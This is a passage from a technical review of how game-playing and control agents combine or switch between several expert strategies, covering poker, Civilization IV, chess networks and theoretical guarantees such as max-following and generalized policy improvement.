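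Gibson and Szafron measured both problems in Leduc Hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards. These results are in thousandths of an ante per hand:

| Strategy | Average winnings | Loss to the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 24.7 | 496 |
| Two experts, assuming everyone follows the base before the handover | 37.8 | 214 |
| Four experts, with the same assumption | 29.2 | 433 |
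| Four experts, assuming only that their own side follows the base | 28.9 | 168 |
| Base and four experts computed together | 45.8 | 160 |

Adding two more experts lowered winnings and doubled the worst-case loss because each brought further assumptions about the opponent. Computing all the pieces together removed the mismatch and gave the best result.

In full-size poker, computing all the pieces together uses so much memory that hands have to be sorted into coarser groups. With three players, the agent whose pieces were computed together lost 4.9 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the separately computed experts with the riskier assumption won 3.1. These experts took over once a player had folded. With only two players left, memory allowed as many as 194,481 groups of hands in the last betting round, compared with 16 in the base strategy. Agents of this type won both three-player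 events at the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

The same algorithm computed the base and the experts, so the improvement came from finer detail rather than different players' ideas. But a composite of human strategies can have the same problem. If one player's opening prepares for that player's own endgame, even a good endgame from another player may not suit it.

### Switching leaders in Civilization IV

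Amato and Shani (2010), in *High-level Reinforcement Learning in Strategy Games*, trained an agent to switch between complete strategies in Civilization IV, a commercial relative of FreeCiv. The game's computer players have the personalities of historical leaders, and the agent could use four of them: George Washington, Frederick II, Mahatma Gandhi and Genghis Khan. Every 10 turns, up to 46 times per game, the agent chose which personality would make all the detailed decisions.

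The agent's state recorded whether it was ahead, level or behind in population, land and military power, and how much land was still unclaimed. Each of these four features had three possible values, which gave 3⁴ = 81 states. The reward at each choice was the agent's score minus the opponent's. Amato and Shani tried three learning methods. The best was Dyna-Q, which builds a model of how the game moves from state to state and uses it for extra practice.

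After 100 training games, the agent played 500 test games against the opponent it had trained with. It won 61.6 percent when it started as Frederick against Washington, compared with 54.1 percent for the standard Frederick. It won 87.4 percent when it started as Gandhi against Genghis Khan, compared with 73.1 percent for the standard Gandhi.

The agent learned to switch personalities based mainly on military power and land. Against Washington, it often chose Genghis Khan's personality when it had the stronger army, and Washington's when the two sides were level and almost all the land was taken. Against Genghis Khan, it was more likely to choose Genghis Khan's personality when it had more land and people but no military advantage, presumably to build up its army. It chose Washington's in many situations, including some where it was already stronger.

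Some of the gain did not depend on switching at the right time. An agent that started as Gandhi and chose personalities at random won 77.6 percent of its games, more than the standard Gandhi, so Gandhi's personality was a poor choice against this opponent. Amato and Shani did not test an agent with Gandhi's starting advantages and Washington's personality for the whole game. It is therefore unclear how much of the remaining gain came from changing strategy during the game and how much from using a better one throughout.

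*Imitating Inscrutable Enemies* (Gillespie, Karneeb and colleagues, 2010) describes JuKeCB, an agent that switches strategy according to what its opponent is doing. JuKeCB watches teams compete for control of points on a map and stores the winners' and losers' policies. In its own games, which last about 50,000 turns, it compares the situation and the opponent's play with its records every 525 turns, then copies the policy that won in the most similar case. When an opponent changed strategy twice during a game, the trained agent stayed ahead in all three stages. It also beat Greedy, a team left out of its training, which is a kind of test the FreeCiv study lacks.

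JuKeCB beat five of the six teams with fixed strategies, but not SmartOpportunistic, which it had watched play. A perfect copy of SmartOpportunistic would have drawn with the original on average. In that match, at least, switching among imperfect copies was worse than following the best expert exactly.

### Grandmasters in one chess network

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) made ten copies of a small chess language model and trained each on the games of one grandmaster. They then joined the five strongest into a single network, averaging some of the copies' parameters and keeping the others separate. At each layer, "routers" select which grandmasters' versions of the separate parameters to use. The routers were trained without labels showing which grandmaster suited which position.

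The models played the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. The original model scored 54.1 percent, the best single grandmaster model 65.6 percent and the mixture about 69 percent. The mixture played best with two grandmasters active at a time and got steadily weaker as more were added. Even with two, it adds their contributions together, so it is partly a blend.

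As a control, Frisoni and colleagues also divided the same games at random instead of by player, trained new experts on the random sets and joined them in the same way. The grandmaster mixture was stronger than the random one, so dividing the games by player helped beyond the effect of having several experts.

However, the mixture may have outscored the best single model only because it made fewer illegal moves, not because its strategy was better. A model lost immediately if it made an illegal move, and the single models made one in roughly 13 to 22 percent of their games. With illegal moves blocked, the five strongest models scored between 76 and 79 percent.

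The grandmaster models were also not very distinct. On average, each model correctly predicted 48.3 percent of its own grandmaster's moves, and the other models correctly predicted 46.6 percent of those moves. Different layers can also favour different grandmasters for the same move. The routers' choices therefore show exactly which parts of the network were active, but they are a much less precise guide to whose style the move reflects.

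### The designers chose the seams

In all these systems, people decided what the separate strategies were and where control could pass between them, often for good reasons. *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (2026) found that a single policy for the card game swung between playing its cards aggressively while ignoring its long-term finances and hoarding money while rarely buying anything. The designers split it into one policy for playing cards and another for shopping, and trained the two together. *Checkmating One, by Using Many* (2024) uses separate chess networks for the opening, the middlegame and the endgame.

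Someone outside the agent can also control when it switches strategy. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes an action-game agent that fights in the style requested. In training, it kept one style throughout each fight, yet it could change weapons on request mid-fight, in an average of 3.5 steps, or less than a second.

The divisions between these agents' parts make switches easy to record but limit what we can learn from the records. Amato and Shani's agent could change leader on turn 20 or 30 but not on turn 25, so the timing of its switches partly reflects the researchers' schedule. Its four personalities were also separate before training began. An agent trained on a mixed collection of games, with no labels for the players and no component for choosing between them, would have to discover both the strategies and when to switch. The success of these hand-built combinations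 does not show that such an agent would discover either.

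## Why switching between experts can beat every expert

An agent that switches experts partway through a game can outperform all of them, even if every move it makes is one that some expert would have made. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) proves that two simple switching rules never do worse than the best expert, and gives an example in which switching earns twice as much.

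Both of Cheng and colleagues' rules use the experts' value functions. Vₖ(s) is the value of state s if expert k plays the rest of the game alone. The rules compare the experts again in every state, where the ranking may have changed, whereas Rubin and Watson's poker agent kept to one imitator for a whole hand.

### Max-following and max-aggregation

At each state, a max-following agent finds the expert with the highest value there and does what that expert would do. The selector that Rietz and colleagues built approaches this rule as its setting η gets smaller, because it then almost always picks the actor with the highest estimated value.

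A max-aggregation agent looks one step ahead. Let f(s) be the highest of the experts' values in state s. For each action a, the agent adds the immediate reward to the average value of f in the state that follows, and takes the action with the highest total:

r(s, a) + E[f(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance events. Max-following produces a composite policy in the strict sense, since every move comes from an expert. Max-aggregation uses only the experts' values, so it may choose an action that no expert would choose.

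A small game shows the difference. It has three moves, each of them left (L) or right (R), and pays out at the end:

- LLL and RRR pay 1/2
- LRR pays 3/4
- LRL pays 1
- the other four sequences pay 0

In an example by Cheng and colleagues, one expert always goes left and the other always goes right, so each earns 1/2 alone. An agent that starts with the left expert and then switches to the right one earns 3/4. If it switches back for the last move, it earns 1. The two experts' overall results are identical, so comparing them would never reveal that switching earns more.

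| Moves so far | Left expert's value | Right expert's value | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| L R | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| R R | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The left and right experts have equal value on the first move, so a max-following agent has to break a tie. If it picks the left expert, it goes left, then follows the right expert (value 3/4 against 1/2), then the left expert again (1 against 3/4), and earns 1. If it goes right first, the right expert has the higher value for the rest of the game and the agent earns only 1/2.

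Max-aggregation avoids this problem here. Going left leads to a state where f is 3/4 and going right leads to one where f is 1/2, so the agent goes left. It makes the same comparison for its next two moves, going right and then left, and earns a reward of 1.

### Why neither rule does worse than the best expert

The proof uses a result called the performance difference lemma. Define the advantage of an action as the immediate reward plus the change in f:

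A(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[f(s′)] − f(s)

For any policy π that starts in state s₀ and plays T moves, the lemma says:

V_π(s₀) − f(s₀) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + A(s₁, a₁) + … + A(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})]

The proof adds up the advantages along one game. Each f(s) appears with a plus sign when the agent reaches s and with a minus sign when it leaves s. These terms cancel, except for −f(s₀) at the start and the f of the final state, which is 0 because no reward remains. The sum is therefore the total reward minus f(s₀), and averaging over games gives the lemma. The proof does not require f to be the value function of an actual policy, which matters because the highest of several experts' values usually isn't one.

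It follows that if a policy's average advantage is never negative in any state, the policy earns at least f(s₀) from every starting state, and so at least as much as any expert. Both rules pass this test:

1. Suppose max-following obeys expert k in state s, so that f(s) = Vₖ(s).
2. Expert k's value in s equals the reward for its next move plus its average value afterwards, so Vₖ(s) = r + E[Vₖ(s′)].
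3. In the next state, f(s′) is at least Vₖ(s′), because f is the highest of all the experts' values. The average advantage is therefore at least r + E[Vₖ(s′)] − Vₖ(s), which is 0.
4. Max-aggregation takes the action with the largest advantage, so its advantage is at least as large as that of max-following, and it cannot be negative either.

The third step also shows where the improvement comes from. The advantage of a max-following move is E[f(s′) − Vₖ(s′)], the average amount by which the best expert in the next state beats the one the agent just followed. The agent's lead over the best expert is the sum of these gains from choosing again. On the path LRL, switching from the left expert to the right one adds 1/4 and switching back adds another 1/4, making up the full difference between 1/2 and 1.

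### When switching gains little

If one expert is best in every state, max-following copies that expert. Max-aggregation can still improve on it by looking one step ahead. In the Pig position where the opponent has 99 points, an agent whose only expert is the "hold at 20" player would hold under max-following, but under max-aggregation it would find that rolling is much better.

Max-following can also beat max-aggregation. The payoffs in the tree can be changed to recreate the situation in a second example by Cheng and colleagues: LLL pays 0.6, LRR 0.7, LRL 1, RLL 0.75 and everything else 0. Max-following starts with the left expert (0.6 against 0) and earns 1. Max-aggregation compares 0.7 on the left with 0.75 on the right, goes right, and earns 0.75. It chooses the worse branch because f is calculated as if one expert will play the rest of the game. The agent will actually keep switching,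 so f can underestimate what it will earn.

Neither rule is guaranteed to find the best play. In *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024) give an example in which one expert can collect a tiny reward immediately, but reaching a far larger reward requires one move by a second expert and then a third expert's play for the rest of the game. No expert can reach the large reward alone, so max-following takes the tiny one. One-step look-ahead would find the large reward, but it could miss a reward that needed two preparatory moves.

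Small errors in the estimated values can also wipe out the benefit of switching, though they do limited damage to the guarantee. In the original tree, an agent that estimated the right expert's value at the start as 0.501 instead of 0.5 would go right and earn 1/2, which is half the possible reward but as much as either expert earns. By the lemma, if the agent always follows an expert whose true value is within β of the highest, it loses at most β per move on average, so over T moves it can fall short of the best expert by at most βT.

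### Learning the values with MAMBA

A real agent rarely knows its experts' value functions. Cheng and colleagues designed an algorithm, MAMBA, that estimates them while it trains a new policy, the learner. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner plays up to a random point in the game, and an expert picked at random plays the rest.
2. The algorithm uses the result to improve its estimate of that expert's value function.
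3. The learner plays a whole game alone, and the algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than f predicted.

MAMBA needs to know only how much reward the experts collect, not which actions they choose, so the learner could match their results with very different moves. A setting λ determines how far ahead the algorithm looks when it evaluates an action. At λ = 0, it makes a one-step improvement on the experts' values, as in max-aggregation, and at λ = 1 it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

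Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a double pendulum, and making the robots HalfCheetah and Ant run. The experts were neural networks whose training had stopped early. On the cart task, the best expert scored 87 and the worst 9. On HalfCheetah, the best and worst scores were proportionally much closer, at 1,726 and 1,395.

The researchers compared runs with one, two, four and eight experts, starting with the best and adding weaker ones. For HalfCheetah and Ant, they list the scores of only four experts. Adding weaker experts generally made the learner improve faster, as one would expect if an expert that is worse overall is still the best in some states. The benefit was smaller on the two robots, which have many more joints and measurements. On the cart and pendulum tasks, with a better set of experts, adding experts beyond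 a certain point made the results worse.

The likely reason is that the number of practice games per round was fixed, so with more experts each value function got less data. MAMBA's formal guarantee is weaker when the values are inaccurate, and more rounds of training alone do not fix this. The guarantee is also weaker when the learner's network cannot represent a good enough policy. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that querying the expert's values does not improve the statistical guarantee if the learner cannot represent the expert's policy.

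MAMBA beat both ordinary reinforcement learning and a method that learns from a single expert on all four tasks. However, the experiments provide little evidence about switching between strategies. The experts differed mainly in how long they had trained, unlike Tatamo and Suomi, who had opposite ideas about expansion. The main comparisons also used λ = 0.9, which is close to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the learner could go well beyond any combination of its experts.

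### Choosing which expert to learn about

MAMBA chooses experts at random, so it spends as much time on bad experts as on good ones. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) introduced MAPS, which instead favours experts whose value is high or still uncertain, much as Rubin and Watson's agent chose its poker imitators.

The analysis of MAPS shows how the amount of data needed grows with the number of experts, K. Let D be the number of tries needed to tell the experts apart in one state, which depends on the length of the game, the differences between the experts' values and the required confidence. Ignoring constant factors, random selection needs K × D tries to identify the best expert in that state, while MAPS needs K + D. If K is 8 and D is 1,000, that means 8,000 tries against 1,008. But D also grows with the number of experts, and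 halving the difference between two experts' values quadruples their contribution to it. Experts with equally good plans, such as Tatamo's and Suomi's rule sets, therefore take the most tries to rank, although choosing the wrong one also loses the least value.

With three experts per task, MAPS outperformed MAMBA and the best expert on three of four control tasks. The exception was Walker-walk, where the experts were already strong and the researchers suspect that early value estimates were poor. On Cheetah-run, MAPS soon used mainly the best expert, while MAMBA kept using all three about equally.

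Following the best expert is still a bad idea in states where the learner has become better than all of them. The same group's *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) therefore adds the learner to the set of experts and updates the learner's value as it trains. On a cart-and-pole task, its algorithm, RPI, scored 645 with three experts and under 600 with any one of them, so the experts complemented one another. On a pendulum task, RPI relied on the experts at first and increasingly on the learner's own values as training continued.

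This can make strategy switches hard to find in a finished agent. The experts can be essential early in training but leave few recognisable stretches in the final play. If the learner outperforms the experts in every situation, which is the best result of combining them, it no longer resembles any of them.

### MaxIteration and robots that switch mid-task

Hussing and colleagues took a more direct approach. Their algorithm, MaxIteration, does not train a new policy to choose moves. It learns which expert to follow at each step, starting with the first:

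1. Estimate every expert's value in the states where games begin, and follow the highest from then on for the first move.
2. Play that first move in many games to see which states it leads to.
3. Estimate every expert's value in those states, and use the estimates to choose whom to follow for the second move.
4. Continue in the same way to the end of the game.

The algorithm therefore learns values in the states that the composite policy reaches, which the experts might never reach alone. In the tree, neither expert alone reaches the state after LR. For K experts and a game of H moves, MaxIteration has to fit about H × K value estimates, however many states the game has.

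The result is guaranteed to fall at most a chosen amount ε short of the worst policy that always follows a nearly best expert, and therefore at most about ε short of the best expert. The average squared error in the values must be proportional to ε³/(KH⁴), so doubling the number of moves, H, makes the permitted squared error 16 times smaller. This is very demanding for a game with hundreds of turns, like FreeCiv.

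The researchers tested a simplified version, which reconsidered its choice of expert only once every several steps, on a simulated robot arm. They sorted 16 tasks at random into pairs. Each pair had two experts, each trained on one of the tasks, and the new task combined elements of both. For example, if one expert could put a box in a bin and the other could push a plate, the new task would be to push the box.

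MaxIteration did at least as well as the better expert on every task, and it completed some tasks that neither expert ever did. Those successes are good evidence that it switched experts within a task, because choosing the right expert for each starting position would not help if neither could finish alone. On other tasks, the robot collected more reward but still failed. MaxIteration also improved more than the best expert did when trained further with the same amount of data, though Hussing and colleagues expect that much more training would eventually let the expert overtake it.

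In another test, the experts were three snapshots from a single training run, and the latest was the best everywhere. MaxIteration simply followed the latest snapshot, as the theory predicts.

### Generalized policy improvement

DeepMind researchers had arrived at a similar rule while studying how an agent could reuse old skills for new goals. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call it generalized policy improvement. Let Qₖ(s, a) be the average reward for taking action a in state s and then following policy k to the end. The agent takes the action for which the highest of these values is largest:

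π(s) = the action a that maximises maxₖ Qₖ(s, a)

If the values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every old one in every state. If each value may be wrong by up to ε, the new policy can be worse than the best old one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in any state, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 200ε.

Generalized policy improvement and max-aggregation choose the same actions in a game without chance, but they can differ when chance is involved. Suppose a gamble leads to one of two equally likely positions. Expert A always wins from the first and always loses from the second, while expert B does the opposite. Generalized policy improvement values the gamble at 1/2, which is the chance of winning if the same expert plays on from either position. Max-aggregation values it at 1, because the agent can pick the right expert after seeing the outcome. If an alternative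 move wins 70 percent of the time, only max-aggregation takes the gamble.

The old policies may have been learned for different goals, so the agent records what each policy achieves in several respects, known as successor features, and weighs them for the current goal. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a walk to work past two cafés. The route through café A is 4 units long, with 3-star coffee and 5-star food. If each unit of distance subtracts 1.5 and each star adds 1, the route is worth −6 + 3 + 5 = 2. When food doesn't matter, it is worth −6 + 3 = −3, which the agent can calculate without walking the route again.

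In the example, the agent sets off on this route because it is the best of the three it knows. At café A it compares the routes again, and a different one, which continues to café B, is now the best. The agent ends up with a better route than any of the three. However, it could go from A to B only because one of its known routes did, since choosing between known policies can't add a connection that none of them makes. The method also differs from joining segments of recorded games, because the agent has to estimate how each policy would continue from states it may not have visited in any recording.

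*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists generalized policy improvement among the main ways to handle new goals without further training. Its claim that the new policy is strictly better than all the old ones is too strong, because no policy can improve on one that is already optimal. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) examines which set of basic behaviours an agent should start with.

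*Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a higher standard than either of Cheng and colleagues' rules guarantees. Its agent learns the probability with which to follow each expert in each state, and is judged against the best possible set of these probabilities. Max-following is one such set, so the best set does at least as well and often better. In both versions of the tree, the best set earns 1.

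The guarantees also assume that the rest of the world doesn't change in response to the agent's switching. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) examines whether generalized policy improvement remains safe when several cooperating agents each combine policies separately. Competitive games raise a similar problem, because an expert's value against one opponent may be wrong against another, or against the same opponent after it adapts. In poker, the expert's value also depends on hidden cards, and Hussing and colleagues leave such partly hidden states to future work.

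### Would ordinary training find the switches?

The theory shows that good switching policies exist and that specialised algorithms can find some of them. But most agents that learn from several players have neither a list of experts nor an estimate of each one's value.

An agent that only imitates experts may never learn to switch between them. Suppose it clones equal numbers of games by the two experts in the tree. Its first move is left or right with equal probability. In the records, every later move repeats the first, so the agent plays LLL or RRR and earns 1/2, however many games it studies. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) shows that when experts pursue different goals, imitation that doesn't separate their data can fail to learn a nearly optimal policy for any trade-off between the goals, even with unlimited data.

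Reinforcement learning can escape this by trial and error. An agent that occasionally tries a right move after a left one will discover the higher payoffs without any knowledge of the experts. This happens quickly in a tree with eight paths. But in a long game, a change of strategy may help only if the agent keeps it up for many moves, and random experiments rarely last that long.

The FreeCiv agent falls between these cases. It had the experts' rules, but its averages measured how well single rules did in games where its own mixture of rules made the later decisions. They didn't measure what would happen if one expert's whole rule set, such as Tatamo's or Suomi's, finished the game. The guarantees for max-following therefore don't apply directly to the agent, although they make it less surprising that it beat all eleven experts.

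Voss and colleagues could have measured the missing values by saving positions from the agent's games and letting each of the eleven rule sets play on from them. If Tatamo's set did best from early positions and Suomi's from later ones, there would have been a good reason to switch. Playing ten games per rule set from each of ten positions would have taken 1,100 partial games, compared with 600 games for the whole of training.

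### Would the switches look like strategies?

Neither rule limits how often the agent switches. Hussing and colleagues describe a game in which one expert only goes right, the other only goes left, and neither can earn more than 2 points. One can picture it as three rooms in a row, with a point for every move into a neighbouring room. Each expert soon reaches a wall and stops earning. A max-following agent turns around at each wall, so it collects 100 points in 100 moves. It switches experts at least every two moves, but an observer would describe its play as a single strategy, walking back and forth, which neither expert uses.

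The agent would follow each expert for longer if it started with the best one and switched only when another expert's value was at least β higher. Each switch would then add at least β to the expected reward, and staying with an expert would not reduce the expected reward below that expert's own value, so the agent would still do at least as well as the best expert from the start. If the reward is the chance of winning, the gains cannot add up to more than 1 − f(s₀). An agent that starts with an even chance and requires an improvement of 0.05 can therefore switch no more than ten times per game on average.

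Some games may give a player reason to stick with one expert's plan even without such a threshold. For example, spending 100 turns building an army makes a warlike expert's plan more valuable and a peaceful expert's plan less valuable. But ordinary training does not guarantee that an agent will stick with a plan.

Even long stretches of play can be hard to trace to the experts. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* used generalized policy improvement to model how people apply old solutions to new problems. When the model could draw on every policy from training, it predicted the same choices as a planner that works out the best action from scratch. The predictions differed only when the researchers limited the model to the policies that had been best for the earlier tasks. Likewise, a game agent's play can reveal that it reuses its experts' strategies, but only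 in situations where those strategies lead to different moves from independent planning.

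## Chess networks trained on many players

The switching rules in the previous section require estimates of future reward, which a network trained only to predict people's moves doesn't have. In the three-move game, a perfect imitator of the left and right experts earns no more than they do. But some chess networks trained only by imitation play better than everyone whose games they learned from. They seem to do this mainly by avoiding the players' mistakes. Avoiding mistakes this way is a form of blending, though its results can look exactly like switching between experts.

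### Outplaying the training data

Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on games played on the website Lichess in 2023. Each network had 50 million parameters and was trained only on games by players rated up to a certain level, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks processed the games as text, one character at a time, and learned to predict the next character. Their input did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

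The researchers rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 (another passage gives about 1450 for the weaker one). The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

The first two networks beat their sources only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a network favors its most probable moves. At temperature τ, the program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. If three moves have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, then at τ = 0.5 they have about 78, 20 and 2 percent. At τ = 0.001, where the networks played best, the first move is practically certain to be chosen.

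### Why sampling at full temperature is not enough

Suppose that k players contribute equally to the data on every position, and that player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x). A perfect imitator gives each move the average of these probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)] / k

The expected reward in a position is the sum of each move's probability times its reward, so averaging the players' move probabilities also averages their expected rewards. An average cannot be larger than its largest member, so at τ = 1 the imitator cannot do better than the best player.

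This proof by Zhang and colleagues treats each position separately, but a similar argument covers whole games. A perfect imitator that uses all the moves so far produces the same mix of games as picking one of the players at random beforehand and letting that player play the whole game, so its average result equals the average of the players' results.

At a temperature near zero, the imitator always takes the move with the highest average probability, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a majority vote. Suppose two weak players each choose the good move 40 percent of the time, and the other 60 percent of the time one makes mistake A and the other makes mistake B. The average gives the good move 40 percent and each mistake 30 percent, so the imitator always plays the good move, although neither player usually did. A literal vote would miss it because it counts only each player's favourite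 move, whereas averaging the probabilities also counts their second choices.

A network can outplay its source even when it imitates only one player, so a network that does this may not have combined any strategies. Suppose that a player has ten legal moves, picks at random 90 percent of the time and plays the best move otherwise. The best move then has a probability of 19 percent and the others 9 percent each, so an imitator at very low temperature plays perfectly.

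The vote in the experiments also differed slightly from the one in the theory, because the networks wrote their moves one character at a time. Knight moves all begin with "N", so if their combined probability is higher than that of any other first character, a network at near-zero temperature writes "N", even when the single most likely move is a pawn move.

### How voting can look like switching

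Voting can also combine players who are good at different things. Suppose positions fall into two equally common regions, and every position has ten legal moves, one of which is best. Player A always finds the best move in region 1 and plays at random in region 2. Player B does the opposite. Both appear equally often in the data for each region. The table shows how often each policy plays the best move.

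| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| Player B | 10% | 100% | 55% |
| Imitator at τ = 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Imitator taking the likeliest move | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In region 1, the best move gets half of A's 100 percent and half of B's 10 percent, for a total of 55 percent. The other nine moves get 5 percent each. At τ = 0.5, the imitator already plays the best move 93 percent of the time.

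Suppose a game begins in region 1 and later moves into region 2. The imitator's play matches A's perfectly at first and then B's, so an observer would report a strategy switch. But the imitator used the same rule throughout: it added up the probabilities for each move and played the move with the largest total. It does not estimate which player is better in each region. It picks A's move in region 1 only because B's probability is spread thinly over ten moves.

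This makes the result fragile. If B always made the same mistake in region 1, the good move and the mistake would tie. If a third player shared B's mistake, it would outnumber the good move two to one. A max-following agent with accurate values would still follow A, because it compares the results of moves rather than how many players choose them.

At low temperature, the imitator also chooses the more popular of two equally good plans. If 60 percent of players attack in a certain position and 40 percent defend just as successfully, it always attacks, so low temperature removes the minority's strategy as well as the players' mistakes.

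### A few much better moves

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games between Stockfish level 1 and the network trained on players rated up to 1000. At each of the network's turns, they sampled 100 moves from it at τ = 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's top choice | Plays one of its top five |
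|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

At the lowest temperature, the chance of winning rose by an average of about 2 percentage points per move. Most of this gain came from a small share of positions, in some of which the chance rose by more than 5 points. In one example, Black's rook is pinned against the queen, and only one rook move avoids a heavy loss of material. As the temperature falls, the network becomes more likely to play that move.

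This pattern fits players who play reasonably until they blunder. It looks much less like a change of strategy, which would alter a long run of moves. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

They suspect that the third network failed because its data were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes. To test this, they measured the entropy of the moves people chose in each position, divided by the maximum possible for that number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move, 1 if all legal moves are equally common, and 0.25 if players split evenly between two of 16 legal moves.

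The average fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500, as the researchers had predicted. But they could measure it only in the roughly 3,000 positions per data set that had more than 100 recorded moves. Most middlegame positions occur just once, so the measure leaves out much of the game. It also cannot distinguish a group of consistent players who disagree from a single erratic player, so it does not measure how many strategies the data contain.

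Another possible explanation is that networks of this size cannot play much above 1500. Frisoni and colleagues built grandmaster models starting from each of these three networks and from a fourth of the same size that was trained on games without a rating limit. The fourth produced clearly stronger models, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues call the removal of errors "skill denoising". It requires experts who all contribute data on the same kinds of situation but make different errors. They distinguish it from skill selection, where experts contribute mostly what they know, and skill generalisation, where the answer requires several experts' knowledge.

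To see how selection works, suppose the two-region example is changed so that A supplies 90 percent of the recorded moves in region 1 and B supplies 90 percent in region 2. An imitator at τ = 1 now plays the best move 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 percent of the time, far more often than either player. The earlier proof does not rule this out because it applies only when the players contribute equally everywhere.

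For two experts, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold if the imitator is to beat both at τ = 1. Let r_a(x) be A's expected reward in situation x and g_a(x) the share of the data on x that comes from A, and likewise for B. Then, averaged over situations:

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g_a(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

The condition requires that the better expert in a situation also tends to supply more of the data on it. With a reward of 1 for the best move, the example gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in both regions. If A and B contribute equally, the second factor is 0 and the condition fails.

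The imitator's reward is g_a r_a + g_b r_b. Because the shares g_a and g_b add up to 1, this exceeds A's reward by g_b(r_b − r_a) and B's by g_a(r_a − r_b). For the imitator to beat both on average, both of these amounts must be positive on average, and adding them gives the condition.

But the condition is not sufficient, because the sum can be positive when only one of the differences is. Suppose A is always right, B is always wrong, and A supplies three quarters of the data everywhere. The formula gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, but the imitator is right only 75 percent of the time and loses to A.

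Skill selection is the closest of these effects to splicing. If expert A dominates the data on early positions and expert B dominates the data on later ones, the imitator will play like A and then like B. Denoising blends the experts, even in the two-region example, where the record looks spliced. Generalisation produces moves that none of the experts would have played.

Chess data may well allow some selection, because players influence which positions they reach. Players who enjoy sharp attacks choose openings that lead to them, so they supply much of the data on such positions. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much selection contributed to their networks' strength.

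### Experiments with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues tested their three effects with factual questions rather than games. They created a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other things connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete sentences such as "The place of death of X is …".

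In the denoising experiment, the models did much better than the experts only at a low temperature. At τ = 1, they were about as accurate as a single expert.

To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert knowledge of some clusters. An expert who is right about a fraction s of a cluster writes down each of its facts with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts never mention clusters they know nothing about, while at α = 0.8 they write down a fifth of those facts and get them all wrong. With enough experts and a high α, the model got nearly everything right, even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts. But the experts' false beliefs were random, so voting may also have contributed to this result.

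Generalisation was much harder. A typical question asked which award a film's screenwriter had won, when one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award. After training on 80,000 two-step examples that a single expert could answer, the model correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that needed two experts. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20 percent.

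Phrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37 percent. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer first raised it to over 60 percent, because at each step the model then only had to select a fact that some expert knew, rather than generalise.

It is unclear how far these figures apply to games, because the value of an opening, unlike the truth of a factual claim, depends on how the player continues.

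### Networks that imitate individuals

A network that represented individual players separately could at least in principle switch between them. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, trained one network to imitate 47,864 Lichess players. The network uses the same set of small add-on modules for every player, and each player's "style vector" of 256 numbers determines how it mixes them. With these vectors, the network predicted 59 percent of moves correctly, compared with 54.4 percent for the version without them.

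The vectors identify people well. The researchers fitted a new vector to 100 games by an unnamed player and looked for the closest match among all 47,864 players. They found the right person 94.4 percent of the time.

A vector trained on the merged games of two players was very close to the average of the players' own vectors. Averaging two players' vectors directly produced moves whose scores fell between those of the two players for features such as danger to the king and use of the bishops. This suggests that a network trained by imitation blends players when it isn't given the player's identity. But the scores are averages over many positions, so a network that played like one player in some positions and like the other elsewhere would also score in the middle.

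When Omi and colleagues gradually moved a weak player's vector towards a strong player's, the win rate against the strong player rose roughly linearly, up to about half. Blending vectors in this way did not produce the gains that voting can.

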